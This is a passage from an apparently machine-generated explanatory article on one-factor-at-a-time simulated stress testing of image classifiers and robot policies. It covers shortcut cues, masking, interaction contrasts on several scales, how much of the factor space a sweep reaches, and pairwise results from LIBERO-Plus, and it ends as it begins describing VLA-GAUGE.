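# Interaction effects and coverage limits of one-factor-at-a-time simulated stress testing

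## What is a simulated stress test, and why vary one factor at a time?

A simulated stress test runs a trained model on scenes generated by graphics software. The tester sets properties of each scene, such as the camera angle, lighting and background, and records when the model fails. Researchers test image classifiers this way, as well as robot controllers, which act in a simulated kitchen or at a simulated table. The software can usually produce far more scenes than anyone could run, so testers have to choose which ones to use. They often start with an ordinary scene and change one property at a time, which requires relatively few runs and gives results that are easy to interpret. Because no scene combines two changes, the test can miss failures that occur only when properties change together.

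### Shortcuts and hidden cues

Testers often want to know whether a model has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions. Such a rule typically relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. Hidden cue reliance is a model's use of a feature that the task does not justify, without its testers knowing.

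In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) created a clear example of a shortcut in a robot simulator. They trained five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, to place a cube on a left or right mat as instructed. In the 400 training episodes, the background was always brown when the target was the left mat and white when it was the right. The models succeeded in 90% to 98% of trials that kept these pairings. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, four of the five models never succeeded, and in every trial they reached with the arm that matched the background, whatever the instruction. The fifth succeeded in 5% of trials, though it did not follow the background. Tests that kept the original pairings would have missed these failures.

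*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts of this kind to training datasets whose parts each contain little variation but differ greatly from one another.

A tester who had only photographs would struggle to make such a swap. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them elsewhere. Photographs of cows on beaches would reveal this failure, but they would also differ from the pasture photographs in light, distance and camera, and any of these could explain a fall in accuracy. Graphics software stores the animal, the camera and the surroundings as separate settings, so the tester can replace the grass and keep the same cow in the same pose at the same distance.

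### How a test runs: the example of 3DB

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for running tests of this kind on vision models. The user first collects 3D models of objects the classifier should recognise, along with environments to put them in, and then picks the properties to vary, which 3DB calls controls. Some controls change the scene before rendering by turning or moving the object, adjusting the camera or lights, hiding part of the object, or replacing its surface texture. Others alter the rendered image, for instance by adding noise.

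A search policy then selects which combinations of settings to render. The built-in policy searches a grid, trying either every point or a random selection, and users can write their own policies. 3DB renders each selected scene, feeds the image to the model, and logs the output. A dashboard reads the logs and displays the scenes that caused errors, the accuracy for each object, and averages over all objects and environments.

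In one published example, the classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that it was partly recognising coffee, since mugs in its training photographs usually contain some. They wrote a new control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and ran a grid search over mixtures, using only viewpoints that show the interior. The prediction stayed the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of those viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while water made "bucket" more likely and milk made "cup" or "pill bottle" more likely. The work took one author less than a day, but somebody had to think of the liquid first, because the program varies only properties that have a control.

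A single control can also change more than one factor. 3DB's background environments light the object, so changing the background changes the lighting. A rendered failure matters only if it would happen outside the renderer. To check this, Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt scenes in a real room and photographed them, using five scenes per object that the classifier had got right and five that it had got wrong. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched the rendering in 85% of cases.

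Leclerc and colleagues first released their paper on 3DB in June 2021, a year before its conference publication. They demonstrated the tool on ResNet-18, a small image classifier that correctly labels 69.8% of its standard validation photographs. The paper's accuracy figures don't show how models in 2026 would perform, but its workflow is less dated. 3DB already let users change several properties together, which is how the team found a failure that occurred only when a particular zoom was combined with a particular background.

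Many newer suites are narrower in this respect. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test a vision-language-action model, GR00T N1.5, on four household tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls. They dim the light, turn the camera, shift the robot's starting position or blur the images, but never do two of these at once. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, describe this as the typical way to evaluate such models. In *Colosseum V2*, however, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) test eighteen single changes and add a nineteenth condition that applies all of them together, so the claim in *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) that existing benchmarks evaluate perturbations only in isolation is too strong.

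### Factors, levels and effects

A *factor* is a property of the scene that the tester sets, and its *levels* are the values the tester tries. In RoboCasa-Shift, light intensity is a factor with levels at 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of normal. The *factor space* is the set of all combinations of levels of all factors in the simulator. The *baseline* is the reference scene, and a *one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) sweep* varies each factor in turn while keeping all the others at their baseline levels.

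OFAT is much older than robot testing. Tarantola and Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, call it the most popular method among mathematical modellers who want to know how a model's output depends on its inputs. They criticise its use, and *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* points out that the statistical literature had already documented OFAT's shortcomings.

The model should usually succeed at the baseline, because if it already fails there, a sweep can measure little further decline. In 3DB's plainest scenes, which showed an object in an easy pose on a white background, accuracy was 100% for a lemon but 13.4% for the mug. A change that made the mug unrecognizable could therefore have lowered its accuracy by at most 13.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by first testing sixteen tasks without any perturbation and keeping only the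 four in which the robot succeeded at least 12 times out of 20. Their results therefore concern tasks that the robot already did fairly well.

The *main effect* of a factor is the change it causes in the outcome, averaged over the settings of the other factors. An *interaction* between factors is the part of their joint effect, measured on a stated scale, that their separate effects do not predict.

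Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of trials at the baseline, 60% in dim light, 45% with a turned camera, and 30% with both. Dim light lowers success by 30 percentage points when the camera is normal and by 15 when it is turned, so its main effect is the average, a loss of 22.5 points. An OFAT sweep would measure only the 30-point loss at the baseline.

If the separate losses add, the predicted success rate with both changes is 90 − 30 − 45 = 15%. The robot succeeds 30% of the time, so there is an interaction of 15 points in its favour. On a ratio scale, dim light leaves two thirds of the baseline success and a turned camera leaves half, which together predict one third of 90%, or 30%. This matches the observed rate, so there is no interaction on this scale. (A joint success rate of 5% would have been worse than either prediction.) Calculating the interaction on any scale requires the success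 rate with both changes, but an OFAT sweep measures only the baseline and the success rate under each change alone.

### How many scenes each design needs

With $k$ factors at $L$ levels each, an OFAT sweep needs the baseline plus $L-1$ other levels of every factor:

$$1 + k(L-1).$$

A full factorial design tests every combination, which takes $L^k$ conditions for $k$ factors at $L$ levels each. RoboCasa-Shift has four factors at four levels, counting the unperturbed one, so varying one factor at a time takes 13 conditions, while a full factorial would take 256. Wang and colleagues ran 20 episodes of each of the four tasks under each of the 13 conditions, for a total of 1,040 episodes. A full factorial with the same number of episodes per task and condition would have taken 20,480.

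A laboratory with enough time could still run that, but a full factorial takes far longer on a somewhat larger simulator. Ten factors at five levels each need 41 scenes in an OFAT sweep and 9,765,625 in a full factorial. At fifteen seconds per scene on one machine, the sweep would take about ten minutes and the factorial more than four and a half years.

Faster simulation lets a full factorial cover only a few more factors. Morgan and colleagues run many environments in parallel on graphics processors and can complete 200 episodes for every pairing of task and perturbation in under half a day. But each extra factor at five levels adds four scenes to a one-factor-at-a-time sweep and multiplies the full factorial by five, so a fivefold gain in speed allows only one more factor in the full factorial. Aranha's lecture slides, *Experiment Design*, recommend simple experiments for this reason,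 even though statistical techniques for detecting interactions exist.

### The case for OFAT

Varying one factor at a time takes fewer tests than trying combinations, which leaves room to repeat each condition often enough for a usable estimate. At least as important, if a model succeeds at the baseline and fails after one change, the tester knows which change made the difference in that scene. *RoboSnap* (2026) gives this reason for applying its perturbations one at a time in tests on physical robots, where changing the lighting means switching off the lights in the room.

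The inference holds only if everything else stays fixed, including the random numbers a robot policy draws as it acts. Wang and colleagues found that the policy did not repeat its actions from run to run until they gave both runs of a pair the same random seed.

Even then, knowing what changed the outcome of a single episode can be less informative than it seems. Under the mildest camera change in RoboCasa-Shift, a turn of at most two degrees, 8 of 80 matched episodes changed outcome. The camera made the difference in each of them, since nothing else differed, but four went from success to failure and four from failure to success, so the overall success rate stayed the same. Some episodes were probably so close to the boundary between success and failure that a small disturbance could change the result in either direction. Wang and colleagues caution against treating the four new successes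 as a sign that the camera change helped.

OFAT results are also easy to report, with one number per factor. LIBERO-Plus, a widely used set of 10,030 variations on simulated robot tasks, assigns each variation to one of seven factors, and *DIVA* (2026) reports a separate success rate for each factor. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models on six of these factors and found weak spots that an engineer can act on, with average success of 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under changes to the robot. The overall score is harder to interpret because LIBERO-Plus weights each factor by its number of variations, so a different mix would give the same model a different score.

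Some tests that are not sweeps also report results by factor. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,200 images from existing collections, image editing and new photographs. The researchers allow an image several labels, because difficult lighting and an awkward viewpoint often occur together, but they record one dominant kind of stress for the analysis by factor.

Finally, testing single changes helps a tester decide how strong each change should be. Ten degrees of camera rotation and a given amount of blur have no common unit, and a level can be so weak that it has no effect or so strong that it makes the scene invalid. Before testing the robot, Wang and colleagues rendered each factor at each level and checked that the scenes started correctly and that the intended property had changed. They then fixed the levels so that the robot's results could not influence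 the choice. Sawada and Kasahara came closer to a common scale by dividing each change by a reference amount for its parameter and setting three severities at 2, 4 and 8 of these units. For errors in the robot's movements, they chose the reference amounts so that the three severities displace the gripper by roughly 10, 20 and 40 millimetres.

Testers can use the results of a sweep to choose levels for tests that combine factors. In RoboCasa-Shift, success averaged 73.8% at the baseline and fell to 55%, 22.5% and zero as the blur increased. No second change could lower the score at the strongest blur, so a tester looking for harmful combinations would do better with one of the milder levels. Dimming the light to 40% had no detectable effect on average. That result is not enough reason to drop light from later tests, because the sweep measured its effect only with a straight camera, a sharp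 image and the robot in its usual place.

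## How can a one-factor sweep miss failures and hidden cues?

Two factors with two levels each make four possible scenes, and a one-factor-at-a-time sweep leaves out the one where both factors change. The outcome is $y_{00}$ at the baseline, $y_{10}$ when only the first factor changes, $y_{01}$ when only the second changes, and $y_{11}$ when both change. It can be a success rate, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

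| | Second factor at baseline | Second factor changed |
|---|---|---|
| First factor at baseline | $y_{00}$ | $y_{01}$ |
| First factor changed | $y_{10}$ | $y_{11}$ (missing from the sweep) |

If the two effects simply add, the first change makes the same difference whether or not the second is in place, so $y_{11} - y_{01}$ equals $y_{10} - y_{00}$. The *additive interaction contrast* is the gap between those two differences:

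$$IC = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}.$$

Medical researchers use the same expression. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* applies it to disease risk in people with one, both or neither of two risk factors. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* applies it to patients who receive one, both or neither of two treatments. In the earlier example of a robot with dim light and a turned camera, the contrast is 30 − 60 − 45 + 90, or 15 points.

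The missing $y_{11}$ can be any success rate from 0 to 1. Suppose the model passes the three tests in the sweep, so that $y_{00} = y_{10} = y_{01} = 1$. The contrast is then $y_{11} - 1$, which can be anywhere from −1 to 0. A value of 0 means the two changes don't interact, and −1 is the most harmful interaction possible for a model that is perfect at the baseline.

### Two cues that stand in for each other

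Suppose a classifier labels a cow correctly whenever there is grass under the animal or a fence behind it, and uses no features of the cow itself. The baseline scene has both. A tester removes the grass, then puts it back and removes the fence.

| Cues removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Grass | 1 |
| Fence | 1 |
| Grass and fence | 0 |

The classifier depends only on these two cues, but removing either one alone has no effect because the other is enough to produce the same decision. This is called *masking*, and it makes the classifier look independent of both cues in the sweep. The contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

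A robot that fails only when the light is dim and the camera is turned would produce the same four numbers. A model that is correct if either cue is present is wrong only if both are missing, so searching for a pair of redundant cues is the same as searching for a two-change failure. The same is true of larger groups. If any one of five cues is enough for the right answer, the model fails only when all five are gone, and a tester who removes up to four at a time will never see an error.

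Philosophers and lawyers know this pattern from cases with two sufficient causes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) discusses a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened but for the act. By that test, neither the match nor the lightning caused the fire, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through a similar case, in which only the two causes together pass the test. An OFAT sweep applies the but-for test to each factor in turn, so it can miss both causes when either alone is sufficient.

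In *Do Interactions Matter?* (1989), the statistician George Box describes an experimenter who wants rabbits and starts with an empty hutch. Adding only a doe produces no rabbits, and neither does adding only a buck, but adding both produces eight baby rabbits. Box also describes an experiment at the ball bearing manufacturer SKF, where an engineer varied three design factors in all eight combinations. Cage design made little difference, but raising the other two factors together increased the bearing's life fivefold. Box thought the company had probably missed this for decades because most engineers changed one factor at a time.

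Factors can interact without an all-or-nothing rule. In a small medical example from *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), raising the likelihood that just one of two tests comes back positive has a minor effect on the calculated probability of a disease, but raising both likelihoods increases it steeply.

Masking can also arise in a model that only adds up evidence. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier that assigns weights to one legitimate feature, the core, and several shortcuts. The classifier is right when the core and the shortcuts that point to the correct answer together outweigh the shortcuts that point to the wrong one. For example, the core could have a weight of 3 and two shortcuts a weight of 2 each. Changing a shortcut here means reversing it so that it points to the wrong answer, not removing it.

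| Shortcuts reversed | Margin for the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 1 |
| First | 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Second | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

The accuracies match those of the cow classifier, with a contrast of −1. The margins are additive, since −1 − 3 − 3 + 7 = 0. The interaction comes entirely from the cut-off at zero, which turns a margin into a right or wrong answer. Alavi points out that a search for shortcuts can stop too early if it looks only for changed answers, and found this in experiments with deep networks. Alavi's procedure therefore ranks changes by how far they move the model's raw score. Here, each reversal lowers the margin by 4 points, so a tester who logged scores would notice both shortcuts in a one-factor sweep.

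Scores won't help with every model. If the cow classifier gives the same score for grass alone, a fence alone and both together, removing only the grass or only the fence won't change the score either.

Between these extremes, a second cue may replace only part of the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe something similar inside language models. When researchers disable one component, a backup sometimes takes over its job, but in one study the backup restored only about 70% of the lost effect. Researchers would still see the remaining 30%, but they would underestimate the original component's importance. Likewise, if removing one cue in a sweep lowers a model's performance by three percentage points, removing its partial substitute too may lower it by far more.

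### The effect depends on the starting scene

Grass appeared to have no effect on the cow classifier because the sweep started from a scene with a fence. Starting the sweep from each of the other three scenes gives different results.

| Starting scene | Accuracy at the start | After changing only the grass | After changing only the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and fence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
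| Fence only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the same classifier, adding either cue to a bare field raises accuracy from 0 to 1. The grass has no effect when the fence is present and the largest possible effect when the fence is absent. Its main effect is the average of the two, 0.5, which none of the four sweeps measures.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the same asymmetry for experiments on the inside of a neural network. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy internal values from one run to the other. They can copy corrupted values into a clean run to see what breaks the right answer, or clean values into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Corrupting one of two components breaks the answer if the network needs both, but does nothing if either is enough. Restoring one has a full effect if either is enough, but does nothing if the network needs both, so each method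 misses a structure that the other finds.

For scenes, this complicates the advice to begin where the model succeeds. A successful baseline is useful for finding a feature the model needs, but redundant cues are easier to find from a baseline where the model fails because all of them are missing. Such a scene may be hard to build, because an animal has to stand on something and whatever replaces the grass may also be a cue.

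A tester could run two sweeps, one starting from the scene with every cue and one from the scene with none. With two on/off factors, the sweeps cover all four combinations. With four factors, they cover only ten of the sixteen combinations, which are the two starting scenes and four single changes from each. The six they miss each have two factors on and two off. A model that fails only when grass and shade are present and the fence and second cow are absent would pass both sweeps.

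The statistician Max Morris proposed a more general remedy in 1991: repeat the sweep from many randomly chosen baselines. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, describe how it works. Each sweep yields an *elementary effect* for each factor, meaning the change in the outcome divided by the size of the step. For an on/off factor this is just the outcome with the factor on minus the outcome with it off. After $l$ sweeps, factor $i$ has $l$ elementary effects $e_{i(1)}, \ldots, e_{i(l)}$, and the tester computes their mean and standard deviation:

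$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} e_{i(j)}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{l-1}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\left(e_{i(j)}-\mu_i\right)^2}.$$

For the grass, about half of the random baselines contain a fence and give an effect of 0, and the rest give 1, so the mean and standard deviation are both near 0.5. A large standard deviation means that the factor's effect varies across baselines, but it does not identify which other factor is responsible. If the factor has more than two levels, the variation may instead come from a nonlinearity in its own effect.

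Repeating the sweep from $l$ baselines takes $l(k+1)$ scenes when each of $k$ factors is changed once per sweep, so ten factors and ten baselines need 110 scenes. Adding baselines makes it more likely that the test will reveal a masked cue, but the chance that any one baseline reveals it falls quickly as the number of redundant cues grows. With five interchangeable cues, each independently present half the time, a given cue matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one baseline out of sixteen.

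### Effects that cancel

Averaging over baselines creates a different blind spot when a factor helps in some settings and harms in others, a pattern known as a *crossover*. The robots that Gerigk and colleagues trained, with a brown background for the left mat and a white one for the right, are a clear case. Take a robot that succeeds in 95% of trials with the original pairings and never when the backgrounds are swapped:

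| Instruction | Brown background | White background |
|---|---|---|
| Left mat | 95% | 0% |
| Right mat | 0% | 95% |

Averaged over the two instructions, success is 47.5% on either background, so the main effect of background is zero. Yet for each instruction, the robot succeeds 95% of the time on one background and never on the other. Relative to the scene with a brown background and the left mat, the interaction contrast is 95 − 0 − 0 + 95 = 190 points. If the separate effects added, changing both the background and the instruction would produce a success rate of −95%.

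Here an OFAT sweep is more informative than the average, because changing the background in any of the four scenes reveals a 95-point effect. But the sweep can still mislead the tester. If it starts with the left mat and a brown background, it suggests that white backgrounds are harmful, even though the robot needs a white background for the right mat. A benchmark that pools both instructions before reporting the effect of background hides even the fact that background matters.

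Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, reveals this kind of effect in image classifiers. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a training set in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and a test set in which each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A classifier that relies on the background should be better at recognising a duck when it appears over water, and worse at recognising a woodpecker there. Both effects show up when accuracy is measured for each of the four combinations of bird and background, but they may disappear when accuracy for each background is averaged over birds.

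### How much of the factor space does a sweep reach?

Most simulators have many more than two factors, and the share of the factor space near an OFAT sweep shrinks quickly as factors are added. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni) makes this argument geometrically, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) repeats it for a wider audience.

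If each of $k$ factors is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the factor space is a cube with sides of length 1. With the baseline at the centre, a sweep moves each factor up and down by at most ½ while holding the others fixed. Every point it tests is therefore within ½ of the centre, inside the ball that just touches the faces of the cube. The corners, where all factors are extreme at once, lie outside the ball.

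The volume of the ball follows from a standard calculation. Let $V_k$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $k$ dimensions. The integral of $e^{-|x|^2}$ over the whole space is a product of $k$ one-dimensional integrals, each equal to $\sqrt{\pi}$, so it equals $\pi^{k/2}$. Adding up the same integral in thin spherical shells, each with surface area $kV_k r^{k-1}$, gives

$$\pi^{k/2} = \int_0^\infty kV_k r^{k-1}e^{-r^2}\,dr = V_k\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}+1\right),$$

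where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions and $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$ for whole numbers. A ball of radius ½ has $(1/2)^k$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Since the cube has volume 1, the ball's share of it is

$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)}.$$

For ten factors this is $\pi^5/(1024 \times 120)$, or about 0.0025.

The ball overstates the sweep's coverage, because the sweep visits only points on $k$ lines through the centre. The *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, is a tighter outline. When the sweep goes to both ends of every line, the hull is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. It consists of $2^k$ equal pieces, each with volume $(1/2)^k/k!$, so it fills $1/k!$ of the cube.

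| Factors | Share of the cube inside the ball | Share inside the convex hull | Corners of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 52.4% | 16.7% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.00003% | 1,024 |

A stress test often starts at one end of each scale instead of the middle, for example with full light and no blur, and makes conditions steadily worse. Its baseline is a corner of the cube, so the argument about the ball no longer applies, but the hull of the sweep still fills only $1/k!$ of the cube.

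*The Beginning and the End* (2013) raises the same objection to arguments that the constants of physics must be finely tuned for life, because those arguments typically vary one constant at a time.

Whether a one-factor sweep finds a failure depends on how many factors must change together to cause it. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a popular account of this work, therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that a sweep over ten factors leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored and equates this with "total blindness" about the model's behaviour away from the baseline. Suppose a robot fails whenever the blur exceeds 90% of its range, whatever the other nine factors are. Those failures fill a tenth of the cube, almost all of it outside the ball, but a sweep that takes blur to its maximum finds the problem immediately. If the robot fails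 only when blur and camera angle both exceed 60% of their ranges, the failures fill 16% of the cube, but a sweep from the centre finds none of them because it never changes both factors together. The volume outside the ball is the same in both cases.

A small random sample also does poorly when coverage is measured by the convex hull. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid, 1992) proves that random points in an $n$-dimensional cube span most of its volume only once there are more than about $2.136^n$ of them. The result holds in the limit of many dimensions, but as a rough guide it suggests about 2,000 points for ten factors. A sweep of ten factors at five levels uses 41 scenes, and 41 random scenes would also span little of the cube. But the random scenes are much more likely to include a failure that needs one particular level of each of two factors,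 when neither level is the baseline. The sweep never includes such a pair. A random scene includes it with probability 1/25, so at least one of the 41 does with probability $1-(24/25)^{41}$, or about 81%.

A one-factor sweep can also predict results in scenes it didn't test if the response is additive. Saltelli and colleagues accept OFAT for a model that is proven to be linear, but the effects needn't be linear as long as each factor's effect doesn't depend on the other factors. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of trials at the baseline and each of ten changes lowers success by 2 percentage points, whatever the other settings. The sweep then correctly predicts 75% success with all ten changes, even though it tested only one change at a time.

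Small interactions can make such a prediction nearly right for two changes but far off for many. If each pair of changes lowers success by one further point, success with two changes is 90% instead of the predicted 91%, an error that few tests would detect. Ten changes contain 45 pairs, which lower success by 45 further points, to 30%.

A one-factor sweep cannot show whether the effects of different factors are additive. For $k$ factors at $L$ levels each, an additive model has one parameter for the baseline and one for each other level of each factor, or $1+k(L-1)$ in total. The sweep has the same number of conditions, so the additive model fits the results perfectly whether or not the response is additive. Evidence of additivity has to come from scenes that combine changes, or from knowledge of how the model being tested works.

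How much this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements* re-examines five engineering systems for which earlier researchers had tested every combination. Under some conditions, changing one factor at a time and keeping the changes that helped led to better designs, on average, than orthogonal arrays, which are balanced plans that vary several factors together. An engineer can stop after finding a better design, but a stress tester also wants to know about failures in untested scenes.

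Testing one extra scene, with every factor at its harshest level, can sometimes rule out failures in all the milder combinations. This works only if no change ever helps the model, whatever the other settings. The nineteenth condition in Colosseum V2, which applies all the changes together, is a test of this kind. A failure there would not show which changes were needed to cause it, and a pass would not rule out failures in milder combinations if there were a crossover, because one change might be hiding the harm done by another.

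## How strongly do factors interact in published tests?

Leclerc and colleagues found a failure that depended on two factors when they used 3DB to render an orange at several zoom levels and against several backgrounds. For each combination, they averaged the classifier's accuracy over random poses. The classifier was generally very accurate at 2x zoom, but it failed against one background, a well-lit mountain scene.

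According to the 3DB paper, examining background and zoom separately would have missed this. But a one-factor-at-a-time sweep would catch it if the baseline already had 2x zoom or the mountain background. The mountain scene may also matter more for its light than for what it shows, because 3DB's backgrounds illuminate the object.

The orange example proves that such failures exist, but it can't show how common they are, because it is a single object, tested on one small classifier and picked to illustrate the tool. To measure their frequency, researchers have to test many combinations and compare each result with a prediction based on the effect of each change alone.

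### Fifteen pairs of changes

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model with about seven billion parameters. The model succeeds in 97.1% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They ran 2,000 trials with each of six kinds of change alone and 2,000 with each of the 15 possible pairs. They left out reworded instructions because the model makes limited use of language, so its scores under rewording could be misleading.

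The table gives success rates in percent, with the changes ordered from mildest to most harmful. The diagonal shows the results for each change alone.

| | Background | Light | Layout | Noise | Camera | Robot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 85.75 | | | | | |
| Light | 67.10 | 82.10 | | | | |
| Layout | 57.00 | 57.20 | 71.75 | | | |
| Noise | 51.05 | 54.00 | 44.55 | 71.50 | | |
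| Camera | 37.70 | 39.65 | 35.95 | 36.70 | 57.30 | |
| Robot start | 29.95 | 29.65 | 24.40 | 22.15 | 19.05 | 39.10 |

Results were worse with every pair of changes than with either change alone. That would happen even without an interaction, since two harmful changes normally do more damage than one. Whether the changes also interact depends on how the researchers predict the rate for both changes together if they don't interact.

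Fei and colleagues define a "compositionality gap" for each pair. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one, $s_{11}$ for the rate with both, and $T$ for the sum of all four. Imagine running equally many trials in each condition and keeping only the successful ones. The share with both changes is $s_{11}/T$, the share with the first change is $(s_{10}+s_{11})/T$, and the share with the second is $(s_{01}+s_{11})/T$. The gap is the first share minus the product of the other two, which is the covariance between the two changes among successful trials:

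$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{T} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{T^2}.$$

Putting both terms over $T^2$ and multiplying out, everything cancels except

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{T^2}.$$

The gap is therefore zero exactly when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} = \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \times \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

This is the ratio scale from the earlier example of dim light and a turned camera, where the fractions of success that remain after each change multiply. It differs from the additive contrast, which measures whether losses add.

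All 15 gaps are negative, so every pair did worse than multiplication predicts. Fei and colleagues checked each gap with a chi-squared test, and 12 of the 15 gave a p-value below 0.05. Some low p-values can arise by chance among 15 tests, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0033. Five pairs are still significant at that threshold: background with camera, background with noise, light with camera, layout with noise, and robot start with noise.

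Five pairs is probably an undercount. The chi-squared test treats the successes as one sample sorted into four groups and ignores that each count comes from exactly 2,000 trials. A success rate of 97.1% varies much less between batches of 2,000 than the test assumes. With the usual binomial error for each rate, 13 of the 15 pairs pass the stricter threshold. That calculation assumes independent trials, but trials on the same task may well succeed or fail together, which would make the evidence somewhat weaker. Even so, all 15 gaps are negative, which is hard to explain by chance.

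### Three scales, three answers

The same data can be compared with other predictions. The pairwise results don't include a rate for unperturbed trials, so the calculations here use the 97.1% rate from the paper's main table. Using this rate also reproduces the published chi-squared values for the two pairs below.

Adding the camera and background losses predicts 57.3 + 85.75 − 97.1, or about 46.0%. Multiplying the surviving fractions predicts 57.3 × 85.75 / 97.1, or 50.6%.

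A third common choice is the log-odds scale. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 97.1% success rate corresponds to odds of 33.5 to 1. The background change alone divides the odds by 5.56, to 6.02, and the camera change alone divides them by 24.95, to 1.34. If the effects add on the log-odds scale, both changes together divide the odds by 5.56 × 24.95, or about 139. That leaves odds of 0.241, a success rate of 19.4%.

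| Pair | Observed | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction | Log-odds prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 37.7% | 46.0% | 50.6% | 19.4% |
| Camera and robot start | 19.05% | −0.7% | 23.1% | 2.5% |

Changing the camera and background together does more harm than the additive or multiplicative prediction, but less than the log-odds prediction. Changing the camera and robot start together does more harm than the multiplicative prediction, but less than the other two. Of the 15 pairs, seven do more harm than the additive prediction, all do more than the multiplicative one, and none does more than the log-odds one. A researcher could therefore truthfully report that changes make each other worse (using the multiplicative prediction), that they partly protect against each other (log-odds), or that the interaction varies from pair to pair (additive).

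Sampling error does not explain the disagreement. On the additive scale, the contrast is −8.25 points for the camera and background and +19.75 points for the camera and robot start, each with a standard error of about 1.8 points.

The additive scale suits a company that wants to know how many extra failures a second change will cause, because it is measured in failures. Multiplying success rates is the natural prediction if each change independently spoils a certain share of otherwise successful trials. Statisticians often use log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes because the predictions always stay between 0 and 100%.

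The additive scale can predict impossible success rates. Its prediction for the camera and robot start together is just below zero, so any possible result would have counted as a positive interaction. The log-odds scale is very sensitive to small errors in a high baseline. If the unperturbed success rate were 96.1% instead of 97.1%, the log-odds prediction for the camera and background together would rise from 19.4% to 24.7%, while the additive prediction would rise by only one percentage point.

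Fei and colleagues conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable", but a consistently negative gap isn't enough to establish this. It rules out only the decomposition in which success rates multiply, and the effects might still combine in a simple way on another scale.

Some interactions remain whatever scale is used to measure success. If effects add on some scale, two changes that lower success equally when applied alone must also lower it equally when each is combined with the same third change. Success rates are nearly equal when layout and noise changes are applied alone, at 71.75% and 71.50%. When each is combined with a background change, the rates are 57.00% with layout and 51.05% with noise, a difference of 5.95 points with a standard error of about 1.6.

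This is better evidence for the conclusion than the gap is, but it has weaknesses. The true single rates for layout and noise could differ by two or three points, and the comparison stands out partly because someone looked for it after seeing the data. The difference nearly disappears (35.95% and 36.70%) when the comparison uses the camera instead of the background. The experiment is evidence of some interaction that no rescaling would remove, probably of a few percentage points in this case.

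Fei and colleagues also attribute the gaps to entangled representations inside the model and to its inability to capture "higher-order dependencies". But the experiment recorded only success and failure, so its results can't identify a cause inside the network. It also never combined three changes, so it provides no evidence about interactions among three or more factors.

### Larger combinations in VLA-GAUGE

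Testing every pair takes many more trials as factors are added. *VLA-GAUGE* varies 33 properties, which it calls attributes, and tests 268 values across them. The attributes fall into 11 groups, such as camera and lighting, and the groups fall into three categories: visual information, spatial structure and the execution of movements. Even with only one value per attribute, there are 528 pairs. At 2,000 trials per pair, testing a single model would take more than a million trials. The researchers instead picked a few combinations in three stages.

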